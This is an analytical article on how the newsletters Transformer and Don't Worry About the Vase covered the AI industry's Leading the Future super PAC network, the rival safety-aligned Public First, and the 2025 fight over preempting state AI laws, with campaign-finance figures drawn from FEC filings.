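# How Transformer and Don't Worry About the Vase covered AI super PACs in late 2025

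## The two newsletters, super PACs and the dispute over state AI laws

In August 2025, investors and executives in the US AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on electing candidates friendly to the industry and defeating others. Before the end of the year, people worried about the dangers of AI had begun to organise their own political funding. Leading the Future had also picked its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan.

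Two newsletters with many readers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, covered these events as they happened. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer from London. Zvi Mowshowitz, who lives in New York, writes Don't Worry About the Vase alone. Both think AI could cause harm on a very large scale and want governments to regulate it, so neither is neutral in the dispute over regulation. They differ in their methods and funding.

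### Transformer

Hashim opened Transformer to the public in 2024, after a year of sending a private weekly summary to people working on AI. In his launch post he called it "unashamedly opinionated", like the Economist, where he used to work, and wrote that AI needs regulation. He also declared his conflicts of interest, having been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised many AI safety groups on their communications. The Centre is a central organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of the great dangers.

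Until September 2025 Hashim did most of the work himself. That month he relaunched Transformer with a managing editor, a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area and an opinion section, and promised many more reported features. Leading the Future therefore launched while Hashim was still working mostly alone, and the later events came after the relaunch. Transformer kept its weekly briefing, which opens with one story and Hashim's comment on it, followed by short items under headings such as "Policy" and "Influence". Lobbying usually appears under "Influence". By April 2026 Transformer had a newsroom of four and more than 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington.

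The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, publishes Transformer, and Hashim is on the center's leadership team. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research and advocacy. According to Transformer's "About" page, funders do not choose or review stories, and staff disclose the relationship when they report on a funder. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* adds that the newsletter takes no advertising and that staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. Reporters also promise to put criticisms to their subjects before publication.

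Published criticism has focused more on Tarbell than on Transformer. Tarbell also pays the salaries of young reporters it places in other newsrooms. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes how one of them, at NBC News, wrote a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofit critics. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was a Tarbell donor, and NBC added a disclosure. Tani, whose employer, Semafor, had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow, advised editors to think twice about the arrangement.

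The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the broader charge that the fellows' articles dwell on the themes their funders care about. Its evidence is thin because it doesn't compare the fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same beat. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy.

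Tarbell does have a point of view. In its Manifund fundraising appeal, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its staff wrote that they want reporters to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. To the extent the objection holds, it applies more directly to Transformer, which Tarbell both publishes and funds, than to a fellow at NBC, who answers to NBC's editors.

### Don't Worry About the Vase

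Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally. His blog first covered rationality, then Covid and then AI, as he recalled in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*. He also runs Balsa Research, a very small policy nonprofit.

Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, one of them a long digest of the week in AI. A typical digest, *AI #139* from October 2025, has 28 sections, starting with everyday uses of chatbots and ending with jokes. In most of them he quotes other people at length, often from social media, and then answers them. One section covers "the rise of the super-PAC, and what to do". The next covers Bores's campaign for Congress, and its line in the table of contents reads "He's a righteous dude." In the same post he told readers that he had signed a public statement against building superintelligence under anything like present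 conditions. He doesn't try to sound detached, and readers can usually see where a quotation stops and his opinion starts.

Everything on Mowshowitz's blog is free, and he describes paid subscriptions as voluntary support. He also consults for $1,000 an hour, or $500 for some noncommercial projects, and clients can commission posts at those rates. He says he turns down "net negative jobs", but his page includes no rule on naming clients. He acknowledges that he works fast, cannot check everything fully and often corrects posts after sending them. He also says he tries to avoid "heavily political topics". Campaign money is close to being one, and he files it under AI regulation.

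### What a donor can do with $10 million

American law offers a rich donor several routes into an election. The cases that follow involve three of them.

The first is hard money, meaning donations straight to a candidate's campaign. Federal law capped these at $3,500 per donor for each election in the 2025–26 cycle, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A donor with $10 million would need more than 1,400 candidates to give it all away, which is more than the two main parties nominate for Congress in a cycle. The attraction is that the candidate decides how to use the money, and campaigns pay lower rates than outside groups for television time close to an election.

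A super PAC (political action committee) has no such cap. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explained that a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but may not give to them or coordinate with their campaigns. Our donor can put the whole $10 million behind a single race. The committee reports the donor's name to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), along with its "independent expenditures", the sums it spends for or against named candidates.

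A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group, named after a section of the tax code. It too can accept the full $10 million, and it does not have to publish the donor's name. It can lobby and run issue advertisements without limit, but election work cannot be its main activity. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings will then generally name the group rather than the original donor. Public filings are therefore a good record of super PACs but an incomplete one of 501(c)(4)s. Leading the Future planned from the start to use both types of organisation.

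### The moratorium on state laws

The money followed a dispute about preemption, Congress's power to override state laws. By mid-2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislators were writing their own. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported 1,093 AI-related bills in the 50 states that year.

On 22 May the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had suggested the idea in 2024. His precedent was a 1998 act that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate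 it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions have to concern the budget, so the Senate's version tied its restrictions to federal funds. States that took a share of $500 million in new money for AI would have had to hold back on AI laws. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, those states also risked losing their part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

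Republican governors and attorneys general objected, and so did several Republican senators. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists their concerns as deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. On Sunday 29 June one of the objectors, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the clause. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses.

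The deal lasted about a day. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Hashim traced its collapse to an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, which suggested that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She withdrew on Monday and sponsored an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at around 4:30 the next morning, 1 July.

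That margin is a poor measure of senators' opinions of the moratorium. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, relayed policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that senators staged a near-unanimous vote to save face once the clause was doomed. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Even the single dissent is ambiguous. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, interpreted Senator Thom Tillis's vote as support for the moratorium, whereas Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

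Both newsletter writers welcomed the result but distrusted it. Hashim had tweeted on the Monday that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight, and had to admit within a day that they had won one. He then argued that anti-tech groups deserved more credit for the win than AI safety groups, because Blackburn had been ready to settle once she thought children and musicians were protected. He bet that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would have passed.

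Mowshowitz likewise found that the decisive opposition had "essentially nothing to do with" his own main worries, though he presumed they had some influence in the background. He wrote that opponents of a bad bill can use any sound objection, but people who want to pass a good one have to state their real reasons. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where he also posts, drew the opposite lesson, that advocates should build a giant coalition around whatever others care about. The vote doesn't show which of them is right, because nobody in it was trying to pass a safety law.

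### One federal rule or fifty state ones

The industry argues that a chatbot is much the same in Texas as in Vermont, so its developer must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or keep up with fifty sets of rules. Another LessWrong commenter asked Mowshowitz whether any significant state law on AI was not in effect a national one. *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, an open letter published a week after the vote, argued that a shifting patchwork of laws would hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits in return. Others emphasized China, including Thierer, who warned that a populist movement now threatened the effort to build more computing power than China. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all pushed for federal policy that would shield them from state rules, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposed the clause.

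Safety advocates replied that the clause would have removed state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn said on the Senate floor, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Mowshowitz added that Congress could later override any state law that caused trouble in practice, while the moratorium would have frozen existing laws. The Future of Life Institute spoke of local protections for families and jobs.

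Much of the dispute over state AI laws depends on whether Congress is likely to pass a national standard. If one is close, a pause on state laws does little harm and spares companies from complying twice. If none is coming, a ten-year pause means ten years without rules. The sponsors offered no standard alongside the pause, so in July 2025 it was more natural to expect that none was coming. A patchwork of state laws is a real concern, but a count of a thousand bills exaggerates it because most state bills never become law. A narrower pause was also possible, and Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* described the failed compromise as a more viable path.

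Two state bills mattered most to safety advocates. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks, in 2024. In July Wiener rewrote its successor, SB 53, as a transparency measure. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reports that the bill would make developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level only the largest projects reach, publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report the most critical safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, opposed even these requirements. In New York, the legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for the largest developers that Bores sponsored, but the governor had not yet decided on it.

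Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it after the July vote. Representative Brett Guthrie said within days that he would look for another route. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, proposed no moratorium but told federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding, as Hashim noted in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. By mid-September, a moratorium was under discussion again in Congress.

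Hashim's four July briefings cover political influence outside elections, and none mentions a super PAC. He reported that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter and OpenAI $620,000, and that OpenAI had filed a complaint in California over a hostile nonprofit's undeclared lobbying payments. In Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, he cited a report that OpenAI had hired Chris LaCivita, who helped run Trump's 2024 campaign. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* had come closer to the subject in June, when it said that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly planned to spend more than six figures against AI bills in New York. Mowshowitz's post on the Senate vote doesn't mention election spending. The super PAC coverage examined here begins in late August with Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty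 politics*, published the week Leading the Future announced itself.

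## The launch of Leading the Future in August 2025

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprinted the press release in September. In it, the organisers described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" with more than $100 million "already committed". The backers they named were Andreessen Horowitz (a16z); Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Perplexity was the only AI company named, though the organisers expected more firms to join within weeks.

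Two political consultants, one from each party, run the network. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Zac Moffatt founded the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He had also been a spokesman since 2023 for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections.

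The organisers planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and to go national in 2026. Their super PACs would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections. Their 501(c)(4)s would develop policy, score legislators on their votes and answer "anti-innovation narratives". They set up two affiliated super PACs for congressional races, Think Big for Democratic contests and American Mission for Republican ones.

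In October they added Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) run by Nathan Leamer. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, mainly to argue for federal instead of state regulation. NOTUS, a Washington news site, explained that such a group's advertisements may name a candidate and criticise the candidate's record on AI, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote against" or "defeat".

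Meta stayed outside the network and set up its own committees. On 26 August it announced one for state races in California, and on 23 September it announced another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races across the country. It promised tens of millions of dollars for each. In Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025), a Meta spokesperson described the second committee as a defence against poorly drafted state technology bills.

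### The organisers' case and Mowshowitz's reply

In a joint statement to the Wall Street Journal, Moffatt and Vlasto said that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI deployment, keep American workers from benefiting and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and that their network would counter it. The organisation also told the paper that it wanted sensible guardrails and was not pushing for total deregulation. In the press release, its leaders promised to oppose both policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI and the people who support them. They didn't name a bill they would support or a rule that a national framework should contain.

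Mowshowitz first wrote about the launch at the end of August in *AI #131 Part 2*, under the heading "The Quest For No Regulations Whatsoever". He asked which laws "anyone involved has ever said a kind word about" if the industry wanted Congress to pass reasonable AI laws. He thought executives' real worry was that Congress would not pass "a law that says we aren't allowed to pass any laws". He wrote that the industry's own money was the only vast force in the dispute apart from public dislike of AI and the technology itself. He said the backers were, perhaps legally, "buying the government, or at least quite a lot of influence on it".

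In his view, the industry, and a16z in particular, had already been flooding politicians with money and was now coordinating better and "pretending less". His evidence for the effect of that money came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who remembered an unnamed congressional staffer saying that a16z spent around $100 million on lobbying, enough to make almost every politician consider falling into line. This account is secondhand, and a sum that large would have to include election money, such as the $47 million that, according to Fortune (2024), a16z had committed to Fairshake by May 2024.

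On the patchwork, Mowshowitz quoted a survey of state bills by the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball set aside the harmless ones and found "only several dozen" that would substantively regulate AI. That is far fewer than a thousand, though still a lot for a small developer to follow.

Leading the Future eventually answered Mowshowitz's challenge in 2026, when it endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Vlasto told CNBC that the group was not against state laws and wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315. But the RAISE Act was already law and the Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315, so the network gave up little by endorsing them. Mowshowitz's reading is consistent with the network's spending in 2025, when it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently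 candid about Leading the Future*.

### Hashim and the crypto precedent

In his Transformer article, published the day after the launch, Hashim wrote little about the organisers' policy case and based his argument on the network's origins.

The Wall Street Journal had reported that Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, and Hashim described how Fairshake worked. He wrote that it and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024. A person familiar with its approach had told the New Yorker that Fairshake would help you if you were pro-crypto and "tear you apart" if you weren't. Many of its advertisements didn't mention crypto at all. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. An employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and one of Fairshake's main donors, said the purpose was to target what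 politicians were most sensitive about, their re-election.

Hashim also wrote that Vlasto worked for both networks, and that Chris Lehane, who had been behind much of Coinbase's political work, was now head of global affairs at OpenAI. The Journal reported that Lehane had joined early conversations about the need to shape AI policy in the industry's favour. Hashim quoted a former Airbnb colleague of Lehane's, who said of his methods there that "the goal was intimidation".

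Hashim's third piece of evidence was the fight over California's SB 1047. Transformer had reported in 2024 that a16z "masterminded" a campaign against the bill that was full of false and misleading claims. Conway had also been involved. Hashim added that Moffatt had worked on misleading advertising for Meta in its battle with TikTok.

Most of the facts in the article come from the Journal and the New Yorker, but the SB 1047 material is Transformer's own. "Dirty" and "obscene" are Hashim's judgements, as is his prediction that talk of China would "doubtless be weaponized" against any regulation. He quoted the network's announcement but no reply to his criticisms, despite Transformer's promise to seek one.

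Hashim's article is weakest where it infers Fairshake's influence from its record. He wrote that Fairshake won almost all the races it spent on, and concluded that such spending "gets results". But a committee can reach a very high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost to Adam Schiff, but nobody knows how she would have done without that spending. The defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio is better evidence, because he was a sitting senator. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Fairshake had bought $12 million of advertising for Brown's opponent by the late summer of 2024. Even so, Brown might have lost anyway, as a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried comfortably.

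Hashim also claimed that Fairshake had probably persuaded many politicians to go easy on crypto for fear of becoming its next target. This effect depends on whether politicians believe the money beat Brown, not on whether it did. Congress started passing crypto bills in 2025, though the new president wanted them too.

There were reasons from the start to doubt that the method would work for AI. Fairshake wanted friendly laws from Congress, but the AI industry's trouble was in the states, where bills often pass far more easily, as Axios pointed out when Meta launched its committee. A donor coalition also has to agree on what it wants. Conway had broken with Fairshake in 2024, in an angry email to a16z's founders and others, because its money was going to Brown's opponent while Schumer was trying to advance a crypto bill. The AI coalition came under similar strain in 2026, when OpenAI backed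 SB 315 and another group funded by a16z opposed it. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, later argued that the crypto playbook doesn't work for AI, and the main test of that was the race in Manhattan.

But Hashim mostly predicted the network's tactics, and was careful not to predict that it would win. Later events give some support to his predictions about tactics. In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts that posed as independent voices.

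### The consultants from Targeted Victory

In December 2025 Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* returned to the overlap between the two campaigns, this time using records to trace several people who had worked at Moffatt's firm. Leamer, the head of Build American AI, was once the firm's vice president of public affairs. Jill Barclay, a former managing director there, was Build American AI's legal president, according to company filings. She had also been treasurer of a group that funded Digital Innovation for America, which attacked politicians sceptical of crypto and reportedly received money from a16z. Josh Arnold, another former executive, had joined a16z that year and was registered to lobby on AI.

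Transformer also found that Build American AI's methods resembled those of Stand With Crypto, which scored candidates on their support for the crypto industry and was run by Logan Dobson, a vice president at Targeted Victory. Build American AI was sending candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, and Transformer suggested that it might be planning its own scores. Transformer could have been firmer, because the organisers had announced legislative scorecards in their August press release.

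The investigation establishes that the same small circle of people worked on both campaigns, but it is weaker evidence that Targeted Victory itself directed the AI effort. The organisers say the firm has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress, so its former staff will turn up in many Washington campaigns. The lead committee also didn't pay the firm in 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, shows that most of the committee's $539,000 in running costs went to Prusik Partners, a management consultancy in Nevada, and the rest to lawyers, a compliance firm and a pollster. The filing doesn't cover affiliates or the nonprofit, which may have paid Targeted Victory.

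### OpenAI's part

In August, Mowshowitz wrote, "OpenAI is helping fund this via Brockman." Hashim was more exact, listing "OpenAI's Greg Brockman" among the founders and giving Lehane's role separately, citing the Journal.

The FEC filing supports Hashim's version. It lists Greg and Anna Brockman as individual donors of $12.5 million each and does not list OpenAI. After employees had complained about the link, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never given to a super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It added that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

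Transformer reported that month that Lehane had advised on setting up the network, including Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believed he had chosen Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. Leamer had told the newsletter by text message in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said the corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

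A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted at the start and had no current involvement. Leamer may have meant OpenAI's president, Brockman, rather than the company itself. Public filings support the denial for the super PACs. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, doesn't have to publish its donors, so the public has only Leamer's word against that of the two organisations. Lehane's part in the founding is well supported, but the public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI paid for the network, through Brockman or otherwise.

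### What was promised and what arrived

The filing also shows that the lead committee had received only $25.1 million by 25 August, about a quarter of the sum announced for the network that day. Almost all of it was a single payment made three days earlier by a16z's management company. The filing attributes half of that payment to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders. Perplexity gave $100,000. The Brockmans' $25 million followed on 12 September, and the committee's only income for the rest of the year was about $211,000 in bank interest.

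Four people supplied $50 million of the $50.1 million that the lead committee raised from donors in 2025. Conway and Lonsdale, both named at the launch, are not on its donor list because they gave to the affiliates. According to NOTUS, Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission.

At the end of January 2026 the network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million, both much larger than the total in the filing. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) calculated a far lower total from federal filings. The figures cover different sets of organisations.

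| What the figure covers | Raised in 2025 | In hand at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead committee alone, from its FEC filing | $50.3 million | $39.3 million |
| Lead committee and affiliated super PACs, from Bloomberg Law | $50.8 million | $49.6 million |
| Whole network including nonprofits, by its own count | $125 million | $70 million |

The affiliates account for most of the difference in cash between the first two rows. The lead committee disbursed $11.0 million in 2025. Of that, $10 million went in equal shares to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December, and they had spent almost none of it by the end of the year. The lead committee gave another $500,000 to Build American AI in October. NOTUS's wording suggests that the nonprofit also received $5 million, but the filing doesn't support this. The lead committee itself made no independent expenditures that year.

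The third row is harder to reconcile. About $20 million of the cash must have been outside the federal super PACs, presumably in the nonprofits, whose accounts are not public. The network says it raised $55 million more than it held at the end of the year, but the federal super PACs had spent less than $2 million between them. Either the nonprofits spent more than $50 million in about four months, although their known advertising campaign cost $10 million, or the $125 million included pledges that had not yet been paid.

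Later payments make pledges the more likely explanation. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the lead committee took in another $25 million between January and March 2026, all from a16z and its founders. Yet the network's own total rose only to "more than $140 million" by mid-April. Unless that figure was very loosely rounded, the network had already counted some of the new money in January.

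The Brockmans, too, promised a second $25 million for 2026, according to a Wired report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy. Two payments of $25 million from a16z's side and two from the Brockmans would total the $100 million announced in August, though this may be a coincidence. The Brockmans' second payment had probably not reached the lead committee by the end of June. The committee had $51.1 million at the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it then passed $20 million to its affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million. It therefore could not have received another $25 million unless it spent about as much elsewhere.

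## The case for rival AI safety money and the founding of Public First

In October 2025, two months after Leading the Future launched, Scott Alexander proposed a way for people worried about AI to counter it. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in effective altruism and AI safety. The title of his essay, *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, refers to his earlier comparison of the $5 billion Americans spent on the 2018 election with the $12 billion they spent on almonds that year. He argued that because so little money is spent on politics, one or two billionaires can distort it, but a committed group of well-off people can also oppose them.

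### A thousand donors with $7,000 each

Alexander's model was AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Many of its supporters can afford to give a candidate the legal maximum, and candidates prefer that hard money to outside advertising. AIPAC also spends heavily to defeat politicians who cross it, so most avoid crossing it. Other PACs, he wrote, give to incumbents who are certain to win and to both sides of close races, mainly so that politicians will take their calls. Fairshake combined the two approaches with far more money, raising $260 million in 2024 against AIPAC's $87 million, by his figures.

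He proposed that a thousand effective altruists each give $7,000 to candidates, for a total of $7 million in hard money. He asked readers to contact the organisers of such an effort, donate to Bores at once and support Wiener when he declared his candidacy. He blamed the movement's slow start partly on FTX, the failed crypto exchange, because people connected with it had led the earlier attempts.

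Not all of the $7 million would have been useful in a race like Bores's, because only half of each $7,000 could go to his primary, which decides the seat in a safely Democratic district. A reader of Transformer later compared $880,000 of hard money with the $25 million that super PACs had spent on AI-related races, and estimated that hard money would have to be about 20 times as efficient to match it, though the ratio of those figures is closer to 28. Alexander's case for hard money also depends on what unnamed consultants told him about AIPAC. When a reader objected that AIPAC was neither especially influential nor an especially big spender, he replied that he was relying on his source.

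### Mowshowitz's argument for an opposing super PAC

A few days later, in *AI #139*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Alexander had not mentioned launching "an oppositional soft money PAC", meaning a super PAC on the safety side. Alexander had mentioned finding "one or two billionaires of your own" but had not developed the idea.

Mowshowitz began with the objection that AI labs, big technology companies and venture capitalists have more money, so trying to match them dollar for dollar "doesn't seem great". But money in a race, he wrote, has "rapidly diminishing marginal returns". He argued that a $200 million fund that can attack anyone who takes a political risk is a big problem if it is unopposed. But if the industry has $1 billion and the safety side has $200 million, the safety side can "mostly neutralize" an attack on any given target. He thought early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic,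 who would soon be able to sell their shares, could pay for such a fund. He presented all this tentatively, as a theory ending in a question mark.

A toy calculation, not Mowshowitz's own, illustrates the argument. Suppose the effect of advertising grows as ln(1 + *x*), where *x* is spending in millions of dollars. An unanswered $20 million attack has an effect of ln 21, or about 3.0. A $5 million reply, a quarter of the attacker's spending, has an effect of ln 6, or about 1.8, and cuts the attacker's lead by more than half, to about 1.25. If one side always outspends the other five to one, as in Mowshowitz's example, its lead on this curve stays below ln 5, about 1.6, however large both budgets become.

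The result depends on the shape of the curve. If effect grew in direct proportion to spending, the $5 million would cancel only a quarter of the attack. The $5 million also has less effect when the candidates have money of their own, because their campaigns have already bought the most useful advertising. If each candidate had spent $3 million before the outsiders arrived, the same $5 million would cut the lead from 1.8 to 1.0.

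Campaign spending very probably has diminishing returns, since voters can only watch so many advertisements. The most expensive industry effort of 2026 is consistent with this. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto groups spent more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, and Brown won. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so his win is little help in working out exactly how returns diminish.

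The claim about neutralising attacks is weaker. The industry chooses where and when to attack, so the defenders have to keep money in reserve and spend it in time. They also have to reassure politicians before any attack. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained why by contrasting AIPAC with SEIU, a large trade union. The union always backs the same side, so it has influence only where it spends, while AIPAC might fund either side, so politicians worry about it even in races where it spends nothing.

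In the toy example, a legislator who sponsors an AI bill faces a $20 million attack that the defenders can reduce but not cancel, while one who stays silent faces no attack. A purely defensive fund makes sponsoring the bill less risky, but silence is still safer. The fund therefore has to offer something more, such as help for sponsors whom nobody attacks, or a credible threat against the other side's candidates.

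Some politicians needed no such protection. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PAC money throughout his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June. His case shows that a politician can defy such pressure and win, but there is no comparable record of politicians who kept quiet.

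### The launch of Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched Public First in late November 2025. According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, they promised in their press release to support candidates who would defend the public interest against people trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation".

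Public First's structure resembles Leading the Future's. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes a Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, led by Carson, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values, led by Stewart. There is also a 501(c)(4), Public First Action. The founders added a third, bipartisan super PAC on 12 December.

Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* cited a New York Times report that the founders hoped to raise $50 million. Daniel Eth, a writer on AI policy, put the figure at $50 million to $100 million in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Eth had earlier expected the AI industry to become as politically dominant as crypto unless something changed, but he now thought Public First was well placed to resist the industry.

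Mowshowitz's post probably did not prompt the launch, since people with money were already planning what he argued for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had reportedly said in September that the company was working on a super PAC strategy.

In December Transformer noted that the safety groups had less money than the industry. Carson agreed but argued that public opinion would make up for it. He told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, while the other had $100 million and 15%. Polls showed broad support for safety rules, but people who support them in a poll don't necessarily vote on the issue. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) in June that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

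### Who paid for it

Anthropic itself, rather than its early employees, supplied the first large sum. In April 2026 Axios reported that the company's $20 million was the only gift Public First had disclosed, although the group said it had more than $50 million in cash. By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson said in the announcement that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Mowshowitz's argument depends on this kind of advance promise. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) put Anthropic's total at $40 million by November.

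Donations from lab employees were smaller, at least in public records. In the second-quarter filings, Axios found $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and more than $2 million from employees of AI labs. Staff may have given much more through the nonprofit. Lab employees also affected the funding balance in a way Mowshowitz had not predicted. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

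Transformer criticised Public First for its secrecy about its funding, even though the two share many political aims. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley and then the group's largest disclosed individual donor, replied that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". It is, and Leading the Future does the same, but a group campaigning for disclosure by AI companies has more reason to name its donors.

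Others object to Anthropic's role. Citation Needed, the tech critic Molly White's newsletter and research project, notes that critics suspect the company of wanting policies that would help its business. White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the small group of companies and investors trying to buy influence over their own regulation.

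A common version of the charge is that an established company can afford paperwork that its smaller competitors cannot. The best reply is that the main state laws Public First's allies defend apply to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not to most small firms. Anthropic could still benefit if the rules cost OpenAI or Meta more than they cost a company that already follows similar practices. Its motives may well be mixed, and neither the size of its gifts nor the content of the bills can establish what they are.

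### Spending and results in 2026

The safety side eventually outspent the industry in federal races. Transformer's tracker of FEC filings, which sorts committees into "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation", showed nearly $28 million from safety groups and $22 million from industry groups in June 2026. Gage found that the tracker's totals had reached $44.4 million and $27.9 million by 6 November.

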